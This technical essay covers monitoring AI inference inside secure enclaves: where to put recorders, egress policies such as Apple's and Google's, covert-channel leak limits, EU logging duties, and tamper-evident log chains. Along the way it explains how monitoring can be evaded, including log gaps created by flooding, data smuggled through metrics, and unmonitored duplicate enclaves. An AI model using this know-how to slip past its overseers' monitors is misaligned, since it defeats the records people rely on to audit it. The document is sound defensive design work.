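A monitor can record the most detail from inside the inference software. There it can capture the tokens, their probabilities, the random draws, the activations and the other requests in the same batch. An investigator needs several of these to reproduce a harmful reply. Only this position gives direct access to the activations, which a probe (a small classifier) takes as input.

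It also needs the most maintenance. Inference programs change often, and a new version may move or merge the step that the monitor records. The developer would then have to adapt the monitor and repeat the paired test. The auditor has to trust whoever writes this software, usually the model owner, because the same program produces the reply and the record of it. Inspecting the source and checking the hash reduce the need for this trust, but a large inference program takes a long time to inspect.

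### A second enclave

A second enclave can do the analysis on separate hardware. Before any data moves, each enclave checks the other's attestation, and the two agree on an encryption key. The model's enclave then sends encrypted copies of its records through the host, which can't read them. Running a computationally demanding classifier in the second enclave doesn't take processing time from the model, but copying the records does.

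This arrangement suits an auditor who wants to keep its alarm criteria secret. Everyone can inspect the second enclave's program, and the auditor then loads the criteria in encrypted form, just as a model owner loads secret weights. The model owner never learns which outputs raise an alarm, so it needs a strict limit on what the second enclave may report. Otherwise the auditor could use the secret criteria to extract trade secrets.

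The second enclave receives only what the first one sends and can't read the first one's memory. Intel TDX has a feature that binds one virtual machine to another as a "service" machine and includes the service machine's hash in the other's measurements. The interface gives the service machine access to the other machine's metadata, such as its settings and state, but a monitor that needed prompts or activations would still require a recorder inside the model's enclave.

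NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a GPU exchange data directly with a network card, as incompatible with confidential mode. Large transfers of activations must therefore go from the GPU to the virtual machine's memory and then across the network, with encryption at both steps.

For a language model, the most practical design is probably to put a small recorder in the inference software and run the analysis in a second enclave. The recorder is short enough to inspect closely, and the auditor can update the analysis without changing the hash of the model's enclave. The recorder still has to be trusted, but this design reduces the amount of code in which a mistake could affect the model.

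### What to record about a decision

The bank's loan model is simpler. The scoring program already holds everything a monitor needs, so it is the natural place for one. A complete record of a decision contains the time, request number, features, score, threshold, resulting decision, model version and any later staff override.

The monitor should record the feature values that the model received, which may differ from those the applicant entered. Suppose an applicant leaves the income field blank and the software fills in the average income. A monitor at the gateway would record a blank, while one in the scoring program would record the average. The bank would need the second record to explain why the model approved this applicant.

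Each record should include the threshold because the bank may change it. Suppose an applicant who scores 0.64 fails when the threshold is 0.65, and another with the same score passes a week later when it is 0.60. Without the thresholds in the records, it would look as if the model had treated the two applicants differently. The monitor should record the model version as a hash of the weights, because the enclave's measurement may not identify them.

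A human override usually happens outside the enclave, perhaps days later, when a loan officer reviews the file in the bank's own system. The monitor can't record it by itself, so the bank has to log the override separately and match it to the model's decision by request number. If officers reverse 300 of the 10,000 decisions made each day, a log of the model's decisions alone will give the wrong final result for 3% of applicants.

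### Getting records out without holding up the model

A monitor inside the enclave has to separate recording from everything slow, such as encryption and network transfers. The usual method has four steps:

1. **Copy.** As soon as the model produces a value, the software copies it into a record with a request number and a time. For text this is cheap, because each new token already goes back to the CPU. Activations and full sets of probabilities need an extra copy from the GPU.
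2. **Buffer.** The software puts the record into a reserved area of the enclave's memory and returns to the model's work straight away. It doesn't wait for anyone to read the record.
3. **Background worker.** A separate thread, preferably on its own processor core, collects records from the buffer. It removes whatever may not leave, compresses the rest and encrypts it for the recipient.
4. **Export.** The worker gives the encrypted package to the host for delivery. It keeps its own copy until the recipient confirms that the package has arrived.

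In confidential mode, the first step, copying data from the GPU, can hold up the model. Programmers normally use an asynchronous function, which starts the copy and lets the program continue. NVIDIA warns that confidential mode can make many of these copies effectively synchronous, so the program waits until each copy has finished. A monitor that adds no delay on an ordinary GPU may therefore delay every token inside an enclave.

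SGLang's developers moved the copying of each new token to a separate worker so that the request scheduler no longer had to wait for it. A monitor could use the same approach, but it would still take up some of the capacity of the link between GPU and CPU, and the delay still needs measuring inside an enclave.

NVIDIA also published measurements in 2026 of how much confidential mode slows a model without a monitor. It ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, with SGLang on its B300 system and varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256. When prompts and replies were both 1,024 tokens long, throughput fell by 2.0–7.5%. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it fell by 1.0–3.6%. Across all the tests, the median time per output token rose by 0.9–8.1%.

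These are the manufacturer's own results, from software recently improved for confidential mode, but they are close to the 1–3% that Asad and Grunseid found on Blackwell GPUs. Like them, NVIDIA attributes much of the loss to the extra time each command to the GPU takes, and a monitor that launches a small routine for every token adds more commands. For the example service, a 7.5% loss would mean 75 fewer tokens a second before any monitoring began.

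### How much data there is to move

The example language model produces 1,000 tokens a second. The next table shows the volume of data for different kinds of record, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes (16 bits) for each activation and each probability in the full set. The record of the 20 most likely tokens uses four bytes for each token's number and four for its log-probability. The last column shows how long a one-gigabyte buffer would last if the network connection failed.

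| Record | Per token | Per second | Per day | Time to fill 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token number, or one probe score | 4 bytes | 4 KB | 0.35 GB | 69 hours |
| The 20 likeliest tokens | 160 bytes | 160 KB | 14 GB | 1.7 hours |
| Activations from one layer | 16 KB | 16 MB | 1.4 TB | 61 seconds |
| Probabilities of all tokens | 256 KB | 256 MB | 22 TB | 3.9 seconds |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.31 MB | 1.31 GB | 113 TB | 0.8 seconds |

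When NVIDIA introduced confidential mode on the H100 in 2023, it measured roughly 4 GB a second between the CPU and GPU, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. Recording every layer would take about a third of that capacity. Newer systems may be faster, and NVIDIA expects hardware encryption on the link to help because data will no longer need to pass through a staging buffer.

The table counts only the tokens the model generates. A model also computes activations for every token of the prompt, and prompts are often longer than replies. In NVIDIA's test with 8,192-token prompts, the model processed eight prompt tokens for each token it generated. At the same ratio, the example service would process 9,000 tokens a second in total. Recording every layer for all of them would produce 11.8 GB a second, almost three times what the H100's link could carry in 2023.

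Analysing the activations on the GPU and copying out only the result moves much less data. A probe that reads one layer turns 16,384 bytes into a four-byte score. But the developer has to choose the probe in advance. If an investigator thinks of a better question a month later, the score won't help answer it, and the activations will no longer exist.

A compromise is to keep scores for every token and full activations for a small sample of requests. Recording all layers for 0.1% of the written tokens would produce 1.3 MB of data a second, or 113 GB a day. A sample this small can reveal common patterns but will probably miss any particular rare event.

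### When the buffer fills

Every buffer has a limit. If records arrive at rate $r$ and leave at rate $s$, a buffer of size $B$ fills after

$$t = \frac{B}{r - s}$$

provided that $r$ is greater than $s$. Suppose the monitor records one layer at 16.4 MB a second and the network can carry only 10 MB a second. A one-gigabyte buffer will fill in about two and a half minutes. A larger buffer postpones the problem but can't solve it if the records keep arriving faster than they leave.

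Once the buffer is full, the software can discard records or make the model wait. Discarding records keeps the monitor passive but leaves the log incomplete. If the software discards the oldest records, an investigator may not find out how an incident began, and if it discards the newest, the log stops while the incident is still going on.

The monitor discards records when its buffer fills, which tends to happen when the service is busy, so the log will underrepresent the busiest periods. Someone who wanted to hide a request could try to create a gap in the log by flooding the service first. The host could do the same by slowing the network. At a minimum, the monitor should number its records and report how many it discarded, so that the recipient knows records are missing.

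Making the model wait keeps the log complete, but the monitor is then no longer passive, and a fault in the monitoring network can stop the whole service. An auditor who thinks a dangerous model should not run without a record might still prefer this rule. The parties should choose the rule openly and include it in the measured settings, because otherwise the operator could change it during an incident.

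The developer could make the choice less harsh by reserving one buffer for text and scores and another for activations. When the network slows down, the monitor would lose activations within a minute or so but could keep the text for days.

The bank's buffer should rarely fill up. Its model produces 10 MB of records a day, so a one-gigabyte buffer would take 100 days to fill. The greater danger is that the host switches the machine off, which erases the enclave's memory and any records still in it. If the monitor exports each record immediately, the bank should lose the records of no more than one or two decisions.

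## How telemetry leaves the enclave without exposing private data

Anyone who decrypts the bank's exported records can see each applicant's income, debts and score, which the enclave was meant to keep from outsiders. More informative records help an auditor understand a decision, but they usually also reveal more about the applicant.

An egress policy specifies which telemetry may leave the enclave and in what form. Encryption protects a record in transit, but the parties still have to agree on what the recipient may learn.

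Telemetry can expose private data even without the obviously private fields. Suppose the bank exports only a count of declined applications, but breaks it down by branch, applicant's age and hour of the day. With 50 branches, 70 ages and 24 hours, there are 84,000 combinations for 10,000 decisions a day, so most of the counts above zero would describe one person. Anyone who knew that a 58-year-old neighbour had applied at a certain branch at three o'clock could look up the result.

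If someone has tampered with a program inside the enclave, the program could also leak private data by hiding it in a permitted record. For example, it could encode letters in the last digits of a response time. Security engineers call this a covert channel, and a filter that looks for names and account numbers won't catch it.

### Apple's pre-specified logs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It runs on servers that Apple designs and operates, so Apple is both the model owner and the host. Apple promises in its technical overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, that even its own staff can't see the data in a request, and that the server deletes the data after replying.

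On an ordinary cloud server, engineers log in remotely when something breaks, and they may accidentally copy user data while fixing it. Apple left remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging out of the PCC software. Engineers get a small set of operational metrics instead, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited beforehand can leave the server. Nobody can load extra software onto a running server, so an engineer who wants a new kind of log during an outage presumably has to wait for the next release.

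A background program called splunkloggingd filters outgoing logs. Apple published the program's source code, and its announcement, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, describes the filter as protection against accidental disclosure. The announcement doesn't explain the filter's rules, so researchers have to look for them in the code. A filter designed for accidental disclosure may not stop a covert channel. It might catch an engineer's mistake, such as an error message that includes the prompt, but still pass a permitted number that a malicious program chose to encode a secret.

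Apple gave outside auditors and some researchers early access to its research tools, then released the tools to everyone. One tool runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac, where a researcher can send it prompts and read the resulting logs. Apple offers $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure and $250,000 for gaining access to request data from outside the protected servers.

A user's device sends requests only to servers whose measurements appear in a public list. But Apple gives itself up to 90 days after listing a version to publish the software. A version whose logs expose private data could therefore serve users for almost three months before an independent researcher could examine it.

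Apple also publishes regular audit reports on PCC, most recently for the period ending 30 April 2026. They cover the provisioning system, through which Apple checks each new server and issues the certificate that users' devices require. The reports are useful evidence that the servers are genuine, but the audits don't test whether the log filter removes private data.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, the most detailed independent study, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) worked mainly from the user's side. They point out that Apple's builds aren't reproducible, so outsiders can't confirm that its source code matches the published program. They also found that the servers didn't always behave as the source code suggests. For example, the code checks the signature on an access token, but the servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros.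 Tokens meant for a single use worked two to five times.

These faults concern access to the service rather than logging, and an attacker would still need a valid single-use token. But they show that the published code, which includes the log filter, is an unreliable guide to what the servers do. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that PCC's replies don't depend on a user's earlier requests. That fits Apple's promise to keep nothing, but it doesn't rule out a forgotten log file, which wouldn't affect the replies.

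One of their findings is that the single-use token, a longer-lived token and a random value stored on the device can together link one person's requests. Apple gives all three only to the server that handles the request. If these harmless-looking values appeared in a log, a reader could tell which requests came from the same person without seeing any of the text.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, is also relying on outside inspection. On 16 September 2026 it added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that runs its models on a separate deployment for each customer. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the company plans to publish all the software that serves the model so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data. The auditors will also need a way, which Apple's researchers still lack, to confirm that the service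 runs the published code.

### Google's list of permitted metrics

Google's Encrypted Zone takes the covert channel more seriously. It runs private programs in sealed compartments called opaque isolates, and a separate program, the enforcer, controls what leaves them. Google assumes that an isolate may be compromised and may try to use its own metrics to smuggle data out. Each metric goes through four steps:

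1. The isolate produces metrics while it handles requests. It uses OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for such data.
2. The enforcer intercepts every metrics message before it leaves the enclave.
3. The enforcer compares the message with a list that the developer wrote in advance. It removes any metric whose name isn't on the list and any label the developer didn't declare. The isolate can't create new metrics while it runs.
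4. The enforcer passes whatever is left to the host's logging system, where the operator can read it.

Each label may take only a small number of values. The bank's count by branch, age and hour would presumably fail this rule, but a count labeled only "approved" or "declined" would pass. The operator can also ask for diagnostics, but only about the enforcer. The operator can't profile an isolate or copy its memory.

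This design lets engineers keep their usual tools. According to Google, the standard alternative is to send all telemetry through a specially written and verified program, which takes a lot of work and limits what operators can see. An auditor can also read a short list of permitted metrics much faster than the code of a large inference program, but must still trust the enforcer.

The current version, a developer preview, has a serious gap because isolates can print text that bypasses the enforcer. Programs normally print messages and errors to two text streams, standard output and standard error, which isolates inherit directly from the surrounding software. If an isolate crashed and printed the prompt it was working on, the whole prompt would leak. Google acknowledges the problem and says the production release will either disable the streams or require a visible emergency procedure to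 read them. Until then, using the preview with real prompts would be unwise.

There may be a second gap, because Google describes limits on names and labels but doesn't mention any limit on the numbers themselves or on how often an isolate reports them. A 64-bit number can hold eight letters, so an isolate that sent one every second could get 691 kilobytes out in a day, or roughly 115,000 words of plain text, without breaking any rule in the description.

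### A classifier that reads everything and reports little

An AI developer can't tell from operational metrics that somebody is asking for help with a weapon, because that requires reading the text. But some business customers buy zero data retention, so the developer deletes their conversations after replying. As *Auditor in a Box*, a blog post on auditing with enclaves, points out, the developer can then check only one message at a time. It would miss a dangerous project that a user had split into several innocent-looking questions.

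*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) proposes a way for the developer to monitor these conversations without being free to read them. A classifier, an openly available language model, runs inside an attested enclave. The developer and the customer both sign a document called a Plan, and the enclave carries out only what the Plan allows. Without this restriction, the customer would have no technical way to check what the classifier looks for. The developer could switch it from searching for bioweapon requests to searching for political opinions just by changing its instructions.

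In *Auditor in a Box*, the Plan first fixes the kinds of question the developer may ask, the form of the answers and the smallest group that a total may describe. The enclave then creates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation. The developer encrypts each conversation with that key and stores only the ciphertext. To run a check, the developer sends the enclave the Plan, the encrypted conversations and the questions. The enclave rejects any question that the Plan doesn't cover and releases only the agreed answers. Widening the Plan's scope requires new signatures from both parties.

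In this version the developer encrypts the conversations, so the customer has to trust the developer not to keep a readable copy. Running the model itself in an enclave would remove that weakness. The measured software could encrypt each conversation before the developer could read it, and the customer could check this through attestation.

In one demonstration, a user submits her own chat messages and the developer may ask what share of them concern work. A language model checks that the question fits the policy before the question runs on the messages. A short script then searches the result for personal data and enforces a minimum group size of three. After one more check by a language model, the developer receives the totals.

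The script provides the firmest protection because it is ordinary code that always applies the same rule. It can force the answer to be yes or no, so that only one bit gets out per run even if hidden instructions in a message take control of the classifier. The Plan should also limit the number of runs, because a developer who can ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions a day can extract 1,000 bits.

The script doesn't guarantee that the classifier's answers are correct. Because the classifier is public, a customer can experiment on a private copy until they find wording that reliably produces a "no". The post suggests either choosing at random among several models, so that an attack has to work on all of them, or letting each party add its own secret filter.

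A customer whom the classifier has wrongly flagged can appeal by giving the enclave more context. A public ledger records every appeal, which exposes customers who keep changing their evidence until one passes. When an appeal succeeds, a language model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as a note that the customer corrected a misspelled name. This summary creates a new leak, because five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 66 bits, far more than the yes-or-no answer that the script protects. Choosing from a fixed list of eight reasons instead would limit the summary to three bits.

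There is little evidence that this works in practice. The prototype runs complete Plans in a real enclave, but anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data. *Auditor in a Box* acknowledges that nobody with a real interest in breaking the system has tested it, and gives no error rates for the classifier. Still, the system is the only one of these designs that lets a monitor use the content of a conversation without giving the text to the people who run the monitor.

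### How much a permitted metric can carry

The parties can calculate the most that a metric could leak, even if the program behind it is malicious. If a metric can take $N$ values and the program reports it $r$ times a day, it carries at most

$$r \log_2 N \text{ bits a day}$$

A metric with 16 possible values carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits per report. At one report a second, that is 4 × 86,400 = 345,600 bits a day, or 43.2 kilobytes, enough for about 7,000 words of plain English. At one report an hour, it is 96 bits a day, or 12 bytes, which is still enough for a 16-digit card number, since that needs 54 bits.

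Low limits on telemetry protect large secrets much better than small ones. At 43.2 kilobytes a day, the language model's 140 gigabytes of weights would take almost 8,900 years to leak. But the host can copy the encrypted weights from storage, so a thief needs only the key. A 256-bit key would leak in 64 seconds at one report a second and in 64 hours at one an hour. The loader should therefore erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and the program that produces the metrics should never have access to it.

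The formula assumes that reports are always the same size and leave on a fixed schedule. If the program controls when a report is sent, the timing carries information too. The limits for individual metrics add up, so 50 metrics of this kind could carry 2.16 megabytes a day.

A slow cable can limit how quickly data leaves the enclave, even if the software fails. Gloria Z notes that a network cable's bandwidth restricts how much data anyone can take out through it, whether or not they follow the security rules. Leaking the weights through a separate monitoring line at 9,600 bits a second would take about 3.7 years. The slow line doesn't protect the main connection, which has to be fast enough to carry the model's replies.

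Reporting less often means learning about problems later. The table shows the delay for the example language model, which sends about two replies a second.

| Reporting rule | Most it can carry in a day | Longest wait for a report | Replies sent in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 values every second | 43,200 bytes | 1 second | 2 |
| One of 16 values every minute | 720 bytes | 1 minute | 120 |
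| One of 16 values every hour | 12 bytes | 1 hour | 7,200 |
| An alarm at any second, at most once per clock hour | 35 bytes | 1 second for the first alarm | 2 |

With hourly reports, the bank could decide 417 applications before anyone noticed a fault. The alarm in the last row is a good compromise because the first warning arrives within a second. Each hour, it can go off at one of 3,600 seconds or stay silent, so it has 3,601 possible outcomes and can leak about 11.8 bits, roughly three times as much as the hourly metric. After going off, it stays silent until the next hour, so it can't show whether the problem is getting worse.

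### Totals and added noise

An enclave can also protect individuals by releasing only totals for groups of people. A minimum group size helps, but it doesn't stop someone from comparing two totals. If a bank reports 61 approvals among 100 applicants and then 62 among 101, the last applicant was approved.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's record, and let $M$ be the procedure that produces the published result. For every possible result $o$, the procedure must satisfy

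$$P(M(D) = o) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') = o)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. One applicant can change a count of approvals by at most one, so the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 14.

Suppose the bank normally approves 6,000 of its 10,000 applicants a day. A 5% fall would mean 300 fewer approvals, which is easy to see despite the noise. In an hour, however, the bank approves about 250 people, so a 5% fall would mean only 12 or 13 fewer approvals. The noise would usually hide that, and the bank would again have to wait longer for a clear signal.

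Repeated reports weaken the guarantee. A chat user who appears in all 24 hourly totals has a combined $\varepsilon$ of 2.4 for the day, which raises the allowed factor from 1.105 to 11. The software also has to cap how many messages each user contributes to a total, because someone who sends 200 messages could otherwise change it by 200. Loan applicants are easier to protect because most appear only once.

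Differential privacy works for tracking gradual changes, such as a drift in the approval rate, but not for detecting rare incidents. If one user asks for help with a weapon, the published total should look almost the same as if that user had never written. To find that user, a developer needs a classifier like the one in the signed Plan. In either case, a trusted component such as Google's enforcer should do the counting and add the noise, because a compromised program could skip that step.

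### The duty to keep logs

Some organisations cannot legally promise to retain nothing. The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace situations where the system might cause harm. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change this period, and banks keep these logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

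The bank in the example is both provider and deployer. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists directly, including credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

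Operational metrics alone are unlikely to satisfy these articles. The Act doesn't list the fields that a credit-scoring log must contain, but a daily count of approvals can't show what went wrong with a particular applicant. A bank that used a system with Apple's or Google's egress policy would need a second, more detailed log.

The bank already holds the applicants' data, so the enclave can encrypt each full record with the bank's own key, send it out and delete its copy. The cloud company retains nothing it can read, and the bank stores about 1.8 gigabytes of logs every six months. The regulator can receive totals with added noise and ask the bank for individual records when it investigates a complaint. The egress policy should therefore set different rules for different recipients.

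A chat service is harder, because the developer may have promised its customers not to keep their conversations. General chat is not usually a high-risk use, but a customer could build a high-risk system on the same model, such as one that screens job applicants. If the customer keeps the logs itself, as the bank does, the developer can keep its promise. Otherwise, the encrypted archive from *Auditor in a Box* is probably the closest fit, although *Auditor in a Box* acknowledges that this is no longer zero retention. The developer could then promise only that it keeps nothing it can read by itself.

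It is unclear whether an archive that neither party can open alone is "under the control" of either, as Articles 19 and 26 require. Authorities can also ask a provider for its logs, so the Plan should say from the start how a regulator gets access.

The archive's key also has to last for the whole retention period. In the post's design, only the same software on the same chip can recover it. If the chip failed or the developer installed an update in the fifth month, nobody could read the earlier logs, and the provider might breach the Act. A separate key service could avoid this by releasing the key to any software version the parties have approved. When the retention period ends, the service can destroy the key, making every copy of the archive unreadable, including any backups the host has made.

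## Whether the telemetry can be believed

Suppose an applicant complains about the bank's loan model, and the regulator asks for the record of her case. The bank supplies a record with a score of 0.58, below the threshold of 0.65. The bank has a reason to hide a mistake, and the record passed through the cloud company's network and the bank's storage. The regulator therefore needs evidence that the record is true.

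A record is authentic if it came from the monitor named in it, and unaltered if nobody has changed it since. A log is complete if no records are missing, and recent if it describes what the model is doing now.

Attestation helps show whether the telemetry is authentic and unaltered. Duddu and He explain in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) that the nonce, a random number from the verifier, also shows that the attestation is recent.

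An attestation describes the enclave but doesn't cover any particular record. To extend it to the records, the enclave creates a new key pair at launch, puts the public key in its attestation and signs every record with the private key. The regulator checks the attestation and then the record's signature. If both are valid, the measured software produced the record and nobody has edited it.

Checking signatures can't detect missing records. If the bank deleted the record of every decision it regretted and handed over the rest, each remaining record would still pass the check. Showing that the records are complete requires other methods, and even the evidence that they are authentic is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on.

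### What the measurement can miss

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs language models in enclaves for tasks such as summarising encrypted messages without Meta reading them. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how the enclave could load hostile code or data while its attestation stayed valid.

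One flaw was that the system loaded a settings file after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta could have added a line to this file that made the system load an extra program library at startup. The library would have run inside the enclave with access to every message. In a monitored enclave, a library like this could replace the function that writes the records. The file is still outside the measurement, but Meta's enclave now accepts only harmless characters in it and rejects the dangerous settings by name.

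The other flaw concerned the tables that list the hardware for the operating system. The host supplies these tables, and the measurement didn't cover them. A malicious host could have listed fake devices and given them access to the enclave's memory. It could then have read users' messages and, in a monitored enclave, taken the key that signs the records and used it to sign forged records. Meta added a startup program that checks the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

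Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists all 28 issues the audit found, eight of them of high severity. One of the eight was that the language model servers didn't verify the GPU's attestation, although the GPU does most of the model's computation. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and explained why it left the other eight, all minor, unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the issues to how Meta built the system rather than to enclaves themselves, but expects other developers to make the same mistakes. One audit can't show how common these mistakes are, but Meta had designed this system specifically to keep itself out, and it took a 12-week review to find them.

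Hashing the weights can cause a similar problem. Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme could give two different models the same hash, without anyone breaking the hash function. Suppose the software joins all the model's files together and hashes the result. A file containing "ab" followed by one containing "c" would then have the same hash as "a" followed by "bc". Including each file's name and length in the hash prevents this.

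Even a complete measurement describes only the launch. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the enclave's operating system on day 40, they can replace a program or change a setting without changing the launch measurement. Gloria Z describes a partial remedy from Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services. A measured program runs first, checks the settings, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report. This extends the evidence to the end of startup. After that, the best protection is to leave out anything that could alter the system, such as a command line or a program for installing software.

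### A second enclave

An attestation describes one enclave, and the host can start another beside it. The other enclave could run a different model or leave out the monitor. Because enclaves are isolated from each other, the monitored one can't detect this.

Gloria Z calls this the "gaping hole" in her plan for using enclaves to enforce a treaty on AI, although she thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. She imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, whose owner secretly diverts 1% of them. Together, those 100 GPUs would perform $10^{17}$ operations a second and reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 116 days, even if every attestation from the other 9,900 were genuine.

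The gap is smaller when users check attestations themselves. An enclave without the monitor has a different measurement, so an app that checks it won't send the enclave a prompt. But loan applicants don't check attestations, because the bank submits their details. A bank that wanted to hide some decisions from its regulator could send those applications to an unmonitored copy of the model.

Every enclave must get the key to the weights from a key-release service before it can load the model. If an independent party runs that service, its log records how many enclaves received the key. This can help catch a dishonest cloud company, but not a model owner who has kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, because the owner doesn't need the key.

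An auditor then has to look for evidence outside the enclave. The regulator could compare the number of applications the bank received with the number of records, or ask for the record behind a particular applicant's letter. For data centres, Gloria Z suggests measuring power and network traffic and comparing them with the declared work. An auditor could also have a GPU run a quick calculation, without warning, on the weights it is supposed to hold. A GPU with something else in its memory would have to fetch the weights first and would return the result too late. She is unsure how much detail power measurements can give without exposing private data, and she notes that researchers have so far tried enclave-based verification mostly on small models.

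### Linking the records

The monitor can make a missing record visible by linking each record to the one before it:

1. It gives each new record the next number in a sequence.
2. It adds the hash of the previous record.
3. It signs the result with the enclave's private key.
4. At a fixed interval it sends a heartbeat, a short signed message with the latest number and hash, even if the model has done nothing.
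5. A witness outside the enclave, independent of the host and the model owner, stores each heartbeat with its time of arrival.

If $r_i$ is the content of record $i$ and $sk$ is the enclave's private key, the hash and signature are

$$h_i = H(i \,\|\, r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{Sign}_{sk}(h_i)$$

The starting value $h_0$ can be the hash of the enclave's attestation, which ties the whole chain to one launch.

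Here are five records from the bank's model, with each hash shortened to four characters.

| Number | Time | Decision | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:04 | Approved | 03b9 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:00:13 | Declined | 7c1e | a45b |
| 3 | 10:00:20 | Declined | a45b | 19d0 |
| 4 | 10:00:31 | Approved | 19d0 | e372 |
| 5 | 10:00:38 | Approved | e372 | 58fa |

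If the bank deletes record 3, the regulator sees the numbers jump from 2 to 4. Record 4 also contains the previous record's hash, 19d0, which doesn't match record 2's hash, a45b. The bank can't renumber record 4 or change the hash inside it, because either change would invalidate the enclave's signature. The monitor has to number records before they enter its buffer, so that records it drops when the buffer is full also leave a gap in the numbers.

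Suppose the host withholds record 5 instead. Records 1 to 4 still form a chain with every number, hash and signature in order, so the regulator can't tell whether there was a fifth decision.

Heartbeats limit how long this can go unnoticed. With one a minute, the witness detects a problem within about a minute, but it can't identify the cause, because a broken cable, a crashed monitor and a host that blocks the messages all produce the same silence. If the connection returns and the enclave sends the missing records, the chain is complete again and nothing is lost. If the host has switched the machine off, the unsent records are lost. At the bank's usual rate, a minute of records covers about seven decisions.

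No cryptography can stop the host from blocking telemetry, because the host controls the network. The parties can only agree in advance on how to treat gaps. A regulator might accept five minutes of missing telemetry a month without explanation and treat anything longer as a failure to keep records, whatever the cause. The bank would then have a reason to choose a reliable host and pay for a second network connection.

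The witness also makes it possible to detect changes to past records. Suppose a thief steals the signing key on Friday and produces a false chain for Monday with valid signatures. The false chain won't match Monday's hashes, which the witness already has. The witness can also detect if the host shows one chain to the regulator and another to the bank.

The witness needs only the hash, which is 32 bytes. At one hash a minute, that comes to 46 kilobytes a day. But a loan record has few plausible values, so a witness could work out the record by hashing guesses until one matched. Adding a random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

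Two parties who distrust each other can act as each other's witness. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), a language model inside an enclave examines a company's private files and answers an outsider's true-or-false questions about them. The model and the company each keep a running hash of every file request and response, sign it and compare results as they go, so neither can later deny what the model read. The company could still plant a file that tricks the model into a false answer, but the signed hashes would preserve proof that the model had read it.

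### Counters and clocks

The host could also exploit a restart. To continue its chain after one, a monitor may save its position, encrypted, on the host's disk. Suppose it saves after record 3 and again after record 5. The host could restart the enclave and supply the older copy, which would decrypt correctly because the monitor encrypted it. The monitor would then write and sign a second version of record 4.

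A monotonic counter prevents this. It is a number in protected hardware that survives restarts and that software can increase but never decrease. The monitor increases it at every save. If the counter is at 5 on restart but the saved copy contains 3, the monitor reports the mismatch. Such counters tend to be slow, so a busy service would increase the counter once per batch of records. The witness can do the same job if the monitor requests the latest heartbeat from it before continuing, but the monitor is no longer passive if it makes the model wait for the reply.

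Counters show the order of events but not when they happened. An enclave usually gets the time from the host or over the host's network, so the host may be able to set the clock back. The host can also pause the enclave for an hour without the software inside noticing.

Two times recorded by an outside witness can limit when the monitor could have made a record. If the witness sends a new random number at 10:05:00 and the monitor includes it in the next heartbeat, the monitor must have signed that heartbeat after 10:05:00. If the heartbeat reaches the witness at 10:05:02, the monitor must have signed it before then. The host can widen this interval by delaying messages, but the signing time will still fall within it.

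WhatsApp's original attestations contained no random number or anything else from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved the attestation and its connection keys for reuse. According to Trail of Bits, the attacker could then have run a fake server anywhere, and users' devices would have trusted it indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the attestation.

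### From request to reply

The monitor signs what enters and leaves the enclave, so its signature doesn't reveal changes made before or after. For example, an applicant's income may have been changed before it reached the enclave, by a typing error or on purpose, and a letter can say "declined" although the enclave recorded "approved". If the enclave encrypts its reply directly for the user's app, nobody in between can change it unnoticed. Otherwise the enclave can issue a signed receipt with the record number and the hashes of the request and reply, which the user can compare with what they sent and received.

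*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that gives users a receipt of this kind and connects it to a safety test. The auditor and the developer first load the test and the model, both encrypted, into an enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result with the hashes of the model and test. Later, another enclave loads the model, confirms that its hash matches the published one and answers users' prompts. With each reply, it signs a statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result. A user who gets a harmful reply can prove to a regulator that the tested model produced it.

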